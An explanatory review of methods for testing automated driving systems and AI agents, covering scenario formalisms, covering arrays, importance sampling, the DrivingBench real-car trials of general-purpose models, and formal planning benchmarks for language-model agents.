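*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) adds abstract scenarios, which matter when the system under test makes its own decisions. They lie between functional and logical scenarios and state in formal logic what must happen without fixing how. An abstract scenario might require that a vehicle cuts in before the car reaches the exit. Software can then search for sequences of events that meet this requirement.

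They also distinguish a concrete scenario fixed before the run from the full course of events recorded afterwards. The tester can set the starting positions and decide how the other vehicles behave, but the rest depends partly on what the tested car does. For example, if it slows down early, the dangerous cut-in may never happen.

### Choosing which combinations to run

Suppose a tester varies five factors in the lane-change test and gives each of them four values:

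- weather: clear, rain, fog or snow
- light: day, dusk, lit night or unlit night
- traffic: sparse, medium, dense or jammed
- time to collision with the nearest vehicle in the next lane: 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds
- road: straight, bend, uphill or downhill

There are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Doing the same for all 21 competencies would take 21,504 tests.

One way to save effort is to require only that every pair of values from different factors occurs together in at least one test. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 in total. A single test covers 10 of them, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 tests are needed. The following 16 are enough.

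| | Day | Dusk | Lit night | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Sparse, 2 s, straight | Medium, 4 s, downhill | Dense, 5 s, bend | Jammed, 3 s, uphill |
| **Rain** | Medium, 3 s, bend | Sparse, 5 s, uphill | Jammed, 4 s, straight | Dense, 2 s, downhill |
| **Fog** | Dense, 4 s, uphill | Jammed, 2 s, bend | Sparse, 3 s, downhill | Medium, 5 s, straight |
| **Snow** | Jammed, 5 s, downhill | Dense, 3 s, straight | Medium, 2 s, uphill | Sparse, 4 s, bend |

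If the car brakes too late whenever fog coincides with a 2-second time to collision, the test at dusk in fog can reveal it. But a fault that occurs only when rain, an unlit night and a bend coincide would go unnoticed, because the only test in rain on an unlit night is on a downhill road. The table contains 160 of the 640 possible three-way combinations. Covering all 640 would take at least 64 tests.

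Engineers call such a table a covering array. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of software failures. This supports the general approach, but the figure is for software in general, and testing only pairs would find fewer failures. According to the paper, a fault may appear only with a larger combination, so testers typically add randomly chosen cases.

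Real factors often can't be combined freely. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for generating driving scenarios, excludes impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a road without a junction. Finding the smallest covering array also becomes very hard as the number of factors grows, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains, so programs usually produce a reasonably small one instead. Using this method, ComOpT still exposed numerous failures in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022).

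Scenarios that cover the whole table can still miss situations that occur on the road, because the tester chose the five factors and their values. The array cannot reveal a fault caused by a sixth factor. There is also no accepted measure of how well a set of scenarios covers a competency, which Shinde and colleagues list as an open problem. They publish no results from running their own scenarios.

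### Other ways to draw up the list

Lists of driving competencies are older than any of these papers. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation recommended 28, adapted from research at the University of California, Berkeley. They included merging at high speed, responding to stopped vehicles and following a police officer's directions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, later added 19 more.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that "navigating a parking lot" can be split into ever smaller skills, and that where to stop is somewhat arbitrary. The number of items on a list of driving skills is therefore a poor measure of how thorough the list is.

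In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew 14 competencies from an existing scenario library. They checked that these included the main types of collision in local records, which made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in one Michigan county in 2021. The operational design domain (ODD) was daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

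Their method goes from logical to concrete scenarios. For a vehicle cutting in, they varied its distance and its speed relative to the tested car. They used 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset to learn which values occur in traffic. Then they graded each possible case by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in the same situation. A case is high-risk if it requires braking as hard as the most extreme 1% of human cases. They left out cases that would be trivially easy or impossible to survive.

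The result was 783 cases, each run three times in simulation. One collision in any run fails the competency. Autoware.Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers, passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs and oncoming cars that strayed into its lane in 71%. It also failed the left turn across traffic, though it crashed in only 2.6% of those runs, so crash rates vary widely among failed competencies.

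Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so these failures came from its decisions, not from poor vision. The failures don't show how well the best commercial systems drive, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match Waymo. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presented an earlier form of the test as a "Driver Licensing Test", so some of the results may be older than the October 2026 paper. On a test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases from two competencies. Ten cases are too few to establish much, and Tesla has since released newer versions.

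The pass mark depends only on collisions, so a system can pass despite excessive caution. Autoware passed the cut-in test but overreacted in 81% of the cases. Liu and colleagues record this on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but the rating does not affect whether a system passes. Reddy and colleagues give a similar example of a car that hits nothing but parks incompetently, across two spaces.

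The Bench2Drive benchmark tests driving systems on short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. It groups its scenarios under five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. It has 44 types of scenario with five routes each, according to *VECTOR-Drive* (2026). A system's score for an ability is its average success rate over the matching scenarios, according to *iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving model.

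Separate scores can show a trade-off that a single total would hide. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) added a speed-selection method to TFv6, an existing driving model. The model's score rose from 89% to 97% for traffic signs and from 40% to 50% for giving way, but fell from 98% to 78% for overtaking and from 92% to 75% for emergency braking.

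Five abilities may still be too few. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), the planning program PLUTO scored 100 out of 100 at getting round a parked obstacle but 13.4 at getting round a construction site. A single score for overtaking would average these two results. But finer categories contain very little data. Giving way covers two types of scenario, with ten routes in total, so TFv6's improvement from 40% to 50% could be due to a single route.

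*AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) has no list of competencies and builds its 300,000 scenarios by combining seven factors: scenario type, driver behaviour, environment, road layout, objective, difficulty and traffic density. A program picks a value for each factor, and a language model turns the combination into a file that a simulator can run. Another program checks the file and sends it back for repair if it breaks the rules. The difficulty level sets numerical targets for the language model, such as a minimum time to collision of 1.5 seconds in a hard scenario and 4 seconds in an easy one.

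This produces scenarios with little effort but does not guarantee variety. Most of the 300,000 take place in the daytime, in clear weather and with good visibility. The grading is even narrower. A run is "unsafe" if the car crashes, runs a red light or comes within half a second of a collision. It counts as reaching the goal safely only if the car stops at a red light and then crosses on green. Any other run is "inefficient" unless the car stops at the red light and stays there. Under the published rules, a car that overtakes perfectly on a road without traffic lights would therefore be labelled inefficient.

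Ferrag and colleagues also wrote 100,000 multiple-choice questions about driving and used them to test 50 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which now have much stronger successors. Choosing the right answer is different from driving. General-purpose models have also attempted to drive a real car on a course marked by cones.

For models like these, a list could also start from what a driver has to understand. In *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding*, Sohn, Reis and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model grasps what is on the road, where it is, how it changes over time and which physical laws and traffic rules apply. These distinctions can help explain a failure. For example, a car might hit a cyclist because it did not recognise the bicycle or because it misjudged its speed. But a model could pass tests of all four and still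 act badly.

### What the lists barely name

All of these lists are strongest on reactions to events such as a vehicle cutting in, where the car has a few seconds to respond. They are much weaker on long plans, keeping commitments and self-assessment.

| List | Closest item to a long plan | Closest item to keeping a commitment | Closest item to self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinde and colleagues' 21 | Completing the trip, as one part of efficiency | Completing a lane change once the car has begun it | Recognising the limits of the ODD and handing over control |
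| Liu and colleagues' 14 | Turning left across traffic | None | None |
| Bench2Drive's five | Overtaking | None | None |
| AgentDrive's seven factors | One objective per scenario | None | None |

*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 m long, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 11 seconds. An older CARLA test used routes of 7 to 10 km. *AdaWM* (2025) notes that cars rarely complete those without errors, and that short routes make it easier to assess each skill. But short routes end before an early mistake can cause trouble later, so they would miss a car that picks the wrong lane two kilometres before its exit.

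A longer plan also involves moving from one behaviour to another, for example from overtaking to merging to leaving the motorway. A car could pass every item on the list and still handle these transitions badly. Shinde and colleagues specify how each behaviour starts and ends, but they say the published literature lacks a formal account of the transitions between them.

Driving does involve commitments to others. A turn signal shows nearby drivers what the car is about to do, and they may slow down to make room. The lane-change specification requires the car to read other vehicles' signals, but it has no criterion for whether the car follows through on its own signals. It would be easy to add a requirement that, after signalling, the car either move over or cancel the signal in good time.

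The nearest thing to self-assessment is fallback, in which a car recognises that it can't continue safely and hands over control or stops somewhere safe. Shinde and colleagues find that existing tests cover it poorly. Even where tests cover fallback, a car can recognise that heavy snow is outside the conditions it was designed for and still fail to notice that it has misread a sign on a sunny day.

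These omissions are reasonable for driving, because separate navigation software usually chooses the route and fatal mistakes tend to happen within seconds. The omissions matter more for an agent that books trips or repairs software, because most of its work is what the driving lists leave out.

### Can a finite list cover rare events?

A car that passes every item may still crash in a situation that nobody listed. Menzel and colleagues concede that a complete set of requirements is impossible for highly automated vehicles. Driving until the rare events occur is also impractical. If a car covers n miles without a crash, its true crash rate is at most 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. People crash about three times per million miles in the Michigan data that Liu and colleagues use, so a car would need to drive a million miles without a crash to show that it is at least as safe. Deaths are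 much rarer, so the same calculation for them requires hundreds of millions of miles. Every software update could, in principle, mean starting the count again.

The list can be defended as a minimum standard, like a human driving test, and on the grounds that most crashes happen in ordinary situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Autoware's results fit this, since right turns and pedestrians are common. But cars spend most of their time in ordinary situations, so most crashes could happen there even if unusual situations were far more dangerous per mile.

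A stronger reply is to add a test that has no fixed list. Liu and colleagues let the car drive whole laps through simulated traffic in which other drivers make dangerous moves far more often than real ones do. They then correct for the exaggeration. If a certain move happens once in 10,000 encounters on real roads and once in 10 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as only a thousandth of a crash. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of a course of events x in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

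crash rate = average of [crash(x) × p(x)/q(x)] over the test runs

where crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated Autoware's rate at 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

The laps also revealed faults that the tests of the 14 competencies had missed. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes tried to steer around an entering vehicle, ran into a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. A scenario list could have included that position only if someone had already known that it mattered.

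Importance sampling makes rare events more frequent, but it cannot produce events that the simulator does not contain. If no simulated truck ever drops a mattress, the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by mattresses, however long the test runs. Liu and colleagues found that their simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real traffic in the area, but they still regard simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods as an unsolved problem. Shinde and colleagues propose labelling records from cars already on the road with the competency and conditions that each stretch of driving involved, which would show testers what their scenarios lack.

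## What happened when general-purpose models drove a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four general-purpose AI models control of a Toyota Corolla in an empty parking lot and asked each one to follow a course marked by cones. The driving tests described so far mostly concern software built for driving. Companies such as Waymo train their systems on enormous quantities of driving data, as Walford (2026) points out in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, whereas these were ordinary commercial models that probably had no special training for driving. Most of the tests described so far also give a car only seconds to react. An attempt in *DrivingBench* could last more than five minutes, long enough for an early mistake to cause trouble later and for the model to notice it.

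### The car and its three tools

The 2022 Corolla carried a comma four, a small computer with cameras that sits on the windscreen and can steer, accelerate and brake. Its software, a modified version of the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot, turned the model's commands into movements of the car but did not choose where to go. The model had three tools:

- `observe` returned images from two cameras, along with the car's speed, its steering angle and the time left on the current command.
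- `set_motion` took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s, a duration between 5 and 60 seconds, and a short reason.
- `stop_now` braked at once.

The car kept moving while the model generated its next command. A new command replaced the one in progress, and if a command ran out before the next arrived, the car braked. At 1 m/s, the car travels ten metres of the 127-metre course if the model takes ten seconds to respond.

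In earlier versions, the model drew a path and the harness steered the car along it. During one development run, the car rolled 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the harness then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues tried shifting each path to the car's new position, but that only hid the delay, so they stopped using paths. In the final version, the model has to allow for its own delay, so the test demands more planning and self-monitoring than the earlier versions did.

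The reason attached to each command is useful for the same purpose. It records the model's stated aim before the outcome is known, though that reason may not be the real cause of the decision.

The course had a left turn, two right turns, some straights and gentle bends, and a 7 by 5 m finish zone, marked with blue cones, where the model had to park. A safety driver sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake and stopped the car if it left the course or was about to hit something. After a failure, the operator returned the car to the start, asked the model what had gone wrong and what it could do better, and let it try again in the same conversation. Each model had up to three attempts. Some models' willingness to drive depended on how the task was framed, but with the final setup every model drove on every attempt.

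### How far each model got

Progress is how far along the course's centre line the car got at its furthest point, as a percentage of the 127 m to the finish zone. Only positions within 4 m of the line count.

| Model | Harness | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49% | 100% | Not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | Cursor | 8% | 11% | 10% |
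| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command and stopped the car there itself. The official time of 5:22 was measured until the operator switched the system off. According to Ramabadran and colleagues' leaderboard, the successful attempt cost $7.74 in model usage. The safety driver ended the other ten attempts by braking, eight of them at the first turn, and the car never hit anything.

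Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would finish in well under a minute, but they did not time anyone. The estimate is plausible, since driving 127 m at the top permitted speed takes 36 seconds. Burnell and colleagues' protocol would require the person to drive using the same three tools, which would probably be much slower than driving with a steering wheel.

Small differences in the table mean little. For example, Grok's best attempt and Sol's are only about six metres apart on the ground. The 4 m allowance also matters for one score, because Astra's first attempt swung as much as 5.4 m wide before it recovered. With a 3 m allowance, that attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%. The models rank in the same order with any allowance between 4 and 6 m.

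### Why the attempts failed

Ramabadran and colleagues attributed the failures to misreading the cones, poor planning, the vehicle's limits, and latency (the delay between seeing and acting). They based this on the camera images, the car's data, the reasons given with each command, and the models' reflections.

Misreading the cones was the most common problem and affected all eight attempts that ended at the first turn. The models could see the cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line of cones the lane was on. On its second attempt, Sol assumed that green cones marked the left edge and red cones the right. It judged that it was centred between the nearest green and red cones, drove straight on, and crossed the line of cones towards a landscaped island. Afterwards it wrote, "The decisive error was assuming that cone color identified boundary side." Sol had already stated this assumption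 in its reason for its last command, so it did not make up the explanation later.

The planning failures are cases of premature commitment. The model reads the scene roughly correctly but commits to a course before it has enough information, or leaves itself no room to correct. Astra's first attempt is the clearest example. On the long straight before the first right turn, it decided that the car was lined up, straightened the wheel and asked for 1.5 m/s. When the corridor bent right, it slowed to 0.7 m/s and asked for full right steering, but the car was already too close to the edge and drifted over the left-hand cones towards an island. Astra changed its plan when the situation changed, but it had already made the mistake of speeding up without checking whether it would still have room to turn.

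The car's limitations contributed a lot to some failures. Openpilot can turn the wheel only once the car is rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving. On its first attempt, Sol detected that the measured steering was still about 1% two seconds into a command. By its last observation, the steering had reached only 17% and the car had gone nearly straight. Even at full steering, the car's tightest turn typically had a radius of about 16 m.

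Latency varied widely between the models. In Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 m in the 17 seconds between the last image Grok received and its final command.

| Model | Median time from previous tool call to a motion command | Commands that replaced one still running | Share of each attempt spent moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 4 of 30 | 85%, 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 1 of 6 | 42%, 46%, 36% |
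| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 0 of 5 | 35%, 39%, 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 0 of 12 | 45%, 15%, 27% |

Letting each command run out stops the car while the model thinks. This prevents the car from driving blind, but it makes the next turn harder because the wheel responds so slowly from a standstill. Fable drove this way throughout. On its second attempt, it acted on an image that was 55 seconds old, but the car had moved only 2.1 m in that time, so the delay did little damage beyond wasting time. Thinking quickly did not guarantee progress either, as Sol was nearly as quick as Astra but made the least progress.

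### Failures with several causes

Fable's third attempt ended at the same right turn as Astra's first. Fable had driven the long aisle well, then asked for "gentle 30% right to follow the curve" at 1.2 m/s for 12 seconds. Full steering means 180° of the steering wheel, so 30% means 54°. The car's 16 m radius corresponds to a wheel angle of about 130°, and the radius grows roughly in inverse proportion to the angle:

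radius at 30% ≈ 16 m × 130/54 ≈ 39 m

In 12 seconds at 1.2 m/s, the car covers 14.4 m. On a curve of that radius, it would turn by about 21° over this distance, but it needed to turn into an aisle that crossed its path. At the 16 m radius, it would have turned by about 52°.

Ramabadran and colleagues attribute this failure to planning, latency and the vehicle. The turn left no margin, Fable sent the command 20 seconds after its last image, and a car with a tighter turning circle might have recovered when the mistake became obvious. The researchers label one failed attempt by each model in this way.

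| Attempt | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first | Committed too early | Latency |
| Claude Fable 5.1, third | Turn too gentle | Latency, turning radius |
| Grok 4.6, second | Latency and an expired command | Misjudged the car's width |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second | Misread the boundary | None listed |

Some of these failures fit more than one label. Grok's second attempt appears here under latency, but Ramabadran and colleagues count it among the eight that misread the boundary. When Astra declared early that the car was "aligned", it may have misjudged where the car was, which would make this a failure of perception as much as of planning. Which cause comes first depends on the rules for assigning failures. Changing one thing at a time would be more informative, for instance by holding the car still while the model thinks. If Fable still chose 30% steering, latency would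 not be the main reason.

The order of the course also affects which failures can appear. Only three of the eleven attempts got beyond the first turn, and premature commitment ended two of those three. Grok and Sol may be just as prone to it, or less so, but they never reached the part of the course where it would have appeared. A tester interested in planning could start every model on the long straight with the lane already clear, much as Shinde and colleagues' scenarios isolate a single lane change.

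### What the models did after reflecting

The models' reflections were largely accurate, and the models often restated the fix at the start of the next attempt, but this doesn't show that they then drove differently.

After its first attempt, Astra wrote that the car had travelled several metres at 1 to 1.5 m/s during several seconds of thinking, and it proposed moving at about 0.5 to 0.8 m/s near bends and islands. On the second attempt, every command it sent was within that range. At its median delay of 4.9 seconds, a car going at 1.5 m/s travels 7.4 m before the next command, and one going at 0.65 m/s travels 3.2 m. Astra also observed 33 times instead of 13, but the second attempt covered twice the distance, so it observed once every 4.1 m instead of once every 5.2 m. The lower speed was therefore probably the more important change.

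Having seen part of the course must also have helped. But Astra's first attempt had ended about halfway round, so it hadn't practised the second half. Better driving, rather than memory of the route, can explain how it drove that half.

Fable's progress rose from 10% to 45% because it corrected its reading of the cones. It began the third attempt by stating that it would keep the diagonal line on its left, then got through the turn with four commands for full left steering. Fable had also noted after the second attempt that the car turned far more than it expected at full steering, and it planned to use 30% as its default. That lesson may have hurt it, since the command that ended the third attempt was for 30% steering.

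The models' instructions may have contributed to this confusion. They gave about 60 seconds as the time for a 90° turn at full steering and 1 m/s, a figure from one calibration run that began at a standstill. With a 16 m radius, a quarter circle is about 25 m long and takes about 25 seconds at that speed. A model that relied on the instructions would have underestimated how sharply the car turned, and could easily have overcorrected.

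Grok's first lesson was to commit to the opening left turn. It steered left immediately on its second attempt, but its result improved only from 8% to 11%. Its next lesson was to "Overlap every command", meaning to send each one before the last ran out, and it began the third attempt by announcing "short overlapping moves". But both of its follow-up commands arrived after the car had stopped, so none of the commands overlapped.

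Grok may have been unable to carry out the plan as stated. Its commands on that attempt were typically almost 18 seconds apart, so any command shorter than that would expire before the next one came. It needed either to send commands more often or to make each one last longer, and the tool allowed up to 60 seconds. Grok had correctly identified that its commands were expiring, but it apparently did not account for how long it took to send the next one.

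Sol's third attempt is the clearest case of a stated fix that didn't help. Sol wrote that it would ignore the colours and treat the continuous line of cones as the left boundary, which was the right correction. It then sent two commands to drive straight and finished at 6% again. Sol had less time to look again because it asked for 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s, owing to a fault in how the car's controller builds up acceleration from a standstill. But neither command included the turn that Sol's own description of the course called for.

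Ramabadran and colleagues compare this to a gap between knowing and doing that other researchers have found in language models playing games. The comparison fits Sol better than Grok, because Grok had not worked out a further step that its remedy needed. Testers should not credit a model with improvement for a good written reflection until its next attempt shows it.

### How far the results can be trusted

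Each model had only one independent trial, because the attempts within a conversation build on one another. A model that can finish the course half the time would still have a 50% chance of failing its single trial. Astra's success shows that it can complete the course, but not how reliably, and the order of the other three models could easily change in a repeat of the test.

The test also compares whole systems, so Fable's long delays may come partly from Claude Code, and Grok's from Cursor. Every system ran at its medium setting for reasoning effort, but that may not mean the same amount of thinking for each model. The cleanest comparison is between Astra and Sol, since both ran in Codex. The difference between 100% and 6% is far too large for a few metres of scoring tolerance to explain, but it is based on only one trial per system.

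The car's steering limits restrict what the results can show about driving in general. When a model requested the full 180° of steering, the wheel turned to a median of 129°, so a model that noticed a mistake late often could not correct it. If the car had turned more tightly, Astra might have finished on its first attempt, and the test would not have recorded its early commitment. The cameras also could not show the ground beside the car or immediately in front of it, which made it harder to judge whether a wheel was about to run over a cone.

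Stronger models have been released since, but there seem to be no published runs with them, and the DrivingBench leaderboard from September 2026 lists only the original four models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon on professional work such as chip design and finance, but not on driving. Ramabadran and colleagues plan to run several independent trials per model, vary the reasoning effort, and build longer and harder courses.

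## Testing multi-step planning

Failures in *DrivingBench* often mixed bad planning with other causes. To test planning by itself, researchers build small artificial worlds and write down every rule in advance. A program can then check each action in a plan, and the result doesn't depend on cameras or steering.

### What counts as a valid plan

A formal planning task has five parts, Π = (S, A, γ, s₀, G):

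- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- A is the set of actions.
- γ is the transition function. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it has no value if the rules forbid a in s.
- s₀ is the starting state.
- G is the set of goal states.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if the rules allow every action when the agent takes it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. A task with no valid plan is unsolvable.

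One of the tasks in a study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, involves two servers, A and B, which can each handle three units of web traffic. Unit 1 is on server A, unit 2 is on server B, and unit 3 is waiting. The goal is to have all three units on A and to have B switched off. The rules allow an agent to switch off a server only when it is empty. The shortest valid plan has four steps:

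1. Take unit 2 off server B.
2. Put unit 2 on server A.
3. Put unit 3 on server A.
4. Switch off server B.

Suppose an agent switches off server B first and then does the other three steps. If the software allowed this, the final state would be the same, and a benchmark that compares only final states would count the plan as a success. But the plan is not executable, because B was still handling unit 2 when the agent switched it off. On real servers, the people using unit 2 would have lost their connection.

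If server A could handle only two units, the task would be unsolvable, and the agent should say so. This world has a limited number of states, so a program can prove that no plan exists by searching all the states the agent could reach.

### From a claimed ability to a measure

Developers often claim that a prompting method or harness design makes a model better at planning or correcting itself, but their evidence is usually only a higher success rate. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues list seven such claims and pair each with a property that testers can check.

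| Claimed competence | Property to check | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the means to an end | The plan reaches the goal | Success rate on solvable tasks |
| Keeping track of the state and the rules | The rules allow every action | Share of plans that are executable |
| Searching ahead | More successes and no wasted steps | Success rate, and shortest possible length divided by actual length |
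| Monitoring and repairing its own work | Fewer failures than the same model has without the technique | Difference between the two on the same tasks |
| Sensing before acting | The agent looks at the current state before each action | Share of actions that follow a look |
| Recognising impossible tasks | The agent calls a task unsolvable only when it is, and always when it is | Share of unsolvable tasks recognised, and number of false alarms |
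| Reasoning efficiently | The benefit justifies the extra cost | Text processed and money spent |

None of these measures relies on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may sound convincing even when the plan is illegal.

The study has 50 tasks in five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-armed robot, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, managing servers, and assigning hospital beds. Two of the ten tasks in each domain are unsolvable. For the 40 solvable tasks, the shortest valid plans have between 2 and 63 steps. Plan length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a long plan for carrying balls repeats a simple pattern, while a short plan for stacking blocks may have to undo one part of the goal to achieve another.

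Models receive each task only in ordinary language. The formal version is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for such tasks, and a program called VAL uses it to check every action. GPT-5 wrote the ordinary-language descriptions from the PDDL files and the researchers checked them by hand, so a few translation errors may remain.

### Planning before acting and planning while acting

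In the study's offline regime, a model reads the description and either returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the online regime, an agent works in a simulated world through tools. Some tools only provide information, such as the current state or the list of rules, while another carries out actions. An illegal action ends the run as a failure. The agent finishes by claiming either that it has reached the goal or that the goal is unreachable.

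Acting step by step may sound harder than writing a plan, but with a large enough budget of tool calls it never has to be. An online agent can look up the objects, the rules, the starting state and the goal, which takes four calls in this study. It can then work out a complete plan exactly as an offline model would, carry it out one action at a time, and submit the result. The world follows the rules in the description, so a plan that is valid on paper also works in the simulation. For a plan with n steps, this takes

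4 + n + 1 calls.

The server task needs 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls. The budget is the larger of 20 calls and three times the length of the shortest plan, so the agent has 20. Even if it checked the state before every action, it would need only 13. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fit within the online budget.

If a model does worse online than offline, the simulated world is therefore not the reason. But the proof only shows that a good online agent is possible, and the harness may still lower a model's score. This study instructed agents to propose one action at a time, which could easily discourage a model from working out the whole plan first. A lower online score may reflect those instructions as well as the model's ability.

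### What four older models did

The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Each model attempted every task once with each of six prompting methods offline and each of three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 runs.

| Model | Best offline result on 40 solvable tasks | Best online result on the same tasks | Unsolvable tasks recognised in 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
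| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 |

All four models are several generations behind current ones such as GPT-6 Astra and lack the training in long reasoning that newer models have. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the study tests techniques designed for models without that training. The percentages are weak evidence of what the best models can do now, but the pattern of failures is still informative.

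Most failures came from illegal actions. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks contained at least one. With GPT-4o's best method, 80% of the plans were executable and 77.5% reached the goal, so nearly all its failures involved an illegal action. Flash-Lite also often produced legal plans that didn't reach the goal. With a plain prompt, 45% of its plans were executable but only 25% reached the goal.

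Among the offline methods, GPT-4o did best with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Its success rate rose from 57.5% with a plain prompt to 77.5%. This 20-point gain could be due to chance, because the study made 20 such comparisons on only 40 tasks, and a difference needed to reach at least 25 points to rule out chance convincingly. Tree of Thoughts generates several partial plans, scores them and continues the best ones. It processed about 22 times as much text as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

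Online, the agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs that included any action, they never looked. The instructions had warned that a single illegal action would end the run and had advised agents to look when unsure.

Looking rarely is not necessarily a fault in these tasks, because nothing in the simulated worlds changes unless the agent acts. An agent that keeps accurate track of its own actions has no need to look. Offline models did better even though they could not look at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the online failures more likely came from overconfident commitment, in which an agent starts acting before it has a complete plan and relies on beliefs it seldom checks. This resembles GPT-6 Astra's premature commitment in *DrivingBench*.

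One of the agent designs added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. Illegal actions still ended 66% of its runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The agent also ran out of calls in 15% of these runs, compared with 0.6% without the critic, because every rejected proposal used up a call. The critic could not look at the state, so it had no information that the agent lacked.

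A better test of sensing would require the agent to look for information, as in the Copenhagen booking task, where it can't know the price of a room until it searches for one.

### Recognising an impossible task

The models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). Twenty-two of those runs were offline, and 13 of the 22 came from one task in which neither of the robot's grippers could ever pick up a ball. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, the models wrongly declared a task impossible only once, so they almost never gave up for any reason.

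The online rules probably made this worse. About nine in ten of the online runs in which the agent failed to recognize an impossible task ended with an illegal action, after which the agent had no chance to discover that it should stop.

Newer models do better on some kinds of impossible task. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models planning problems from 22 fields, including 400 that were impossible for one of four reasons. These are the percentages of impossible tasks that some of the models correctly refused.

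| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

The first three models have since had stronger successors. GPT-4o's results are the most useful here because it was tested in both studies. It refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but in the formal worlds it recognised an impossible task in only 14 of 90 runs. This is probably because a model can spot a contradiction by reading the request carefully, whereas other impossible tasks look normal. In one of the formal tasks, for example, the destination city has no truck. To see that the delivery is impossible, a model has to consider every route the package could take.

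These may be separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked 11 small open models 1,040 questions about planning tasks and looked for the simplest statistical model that explained the answers. The best one had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with a separate difficulty for each, b₁ and b₂:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

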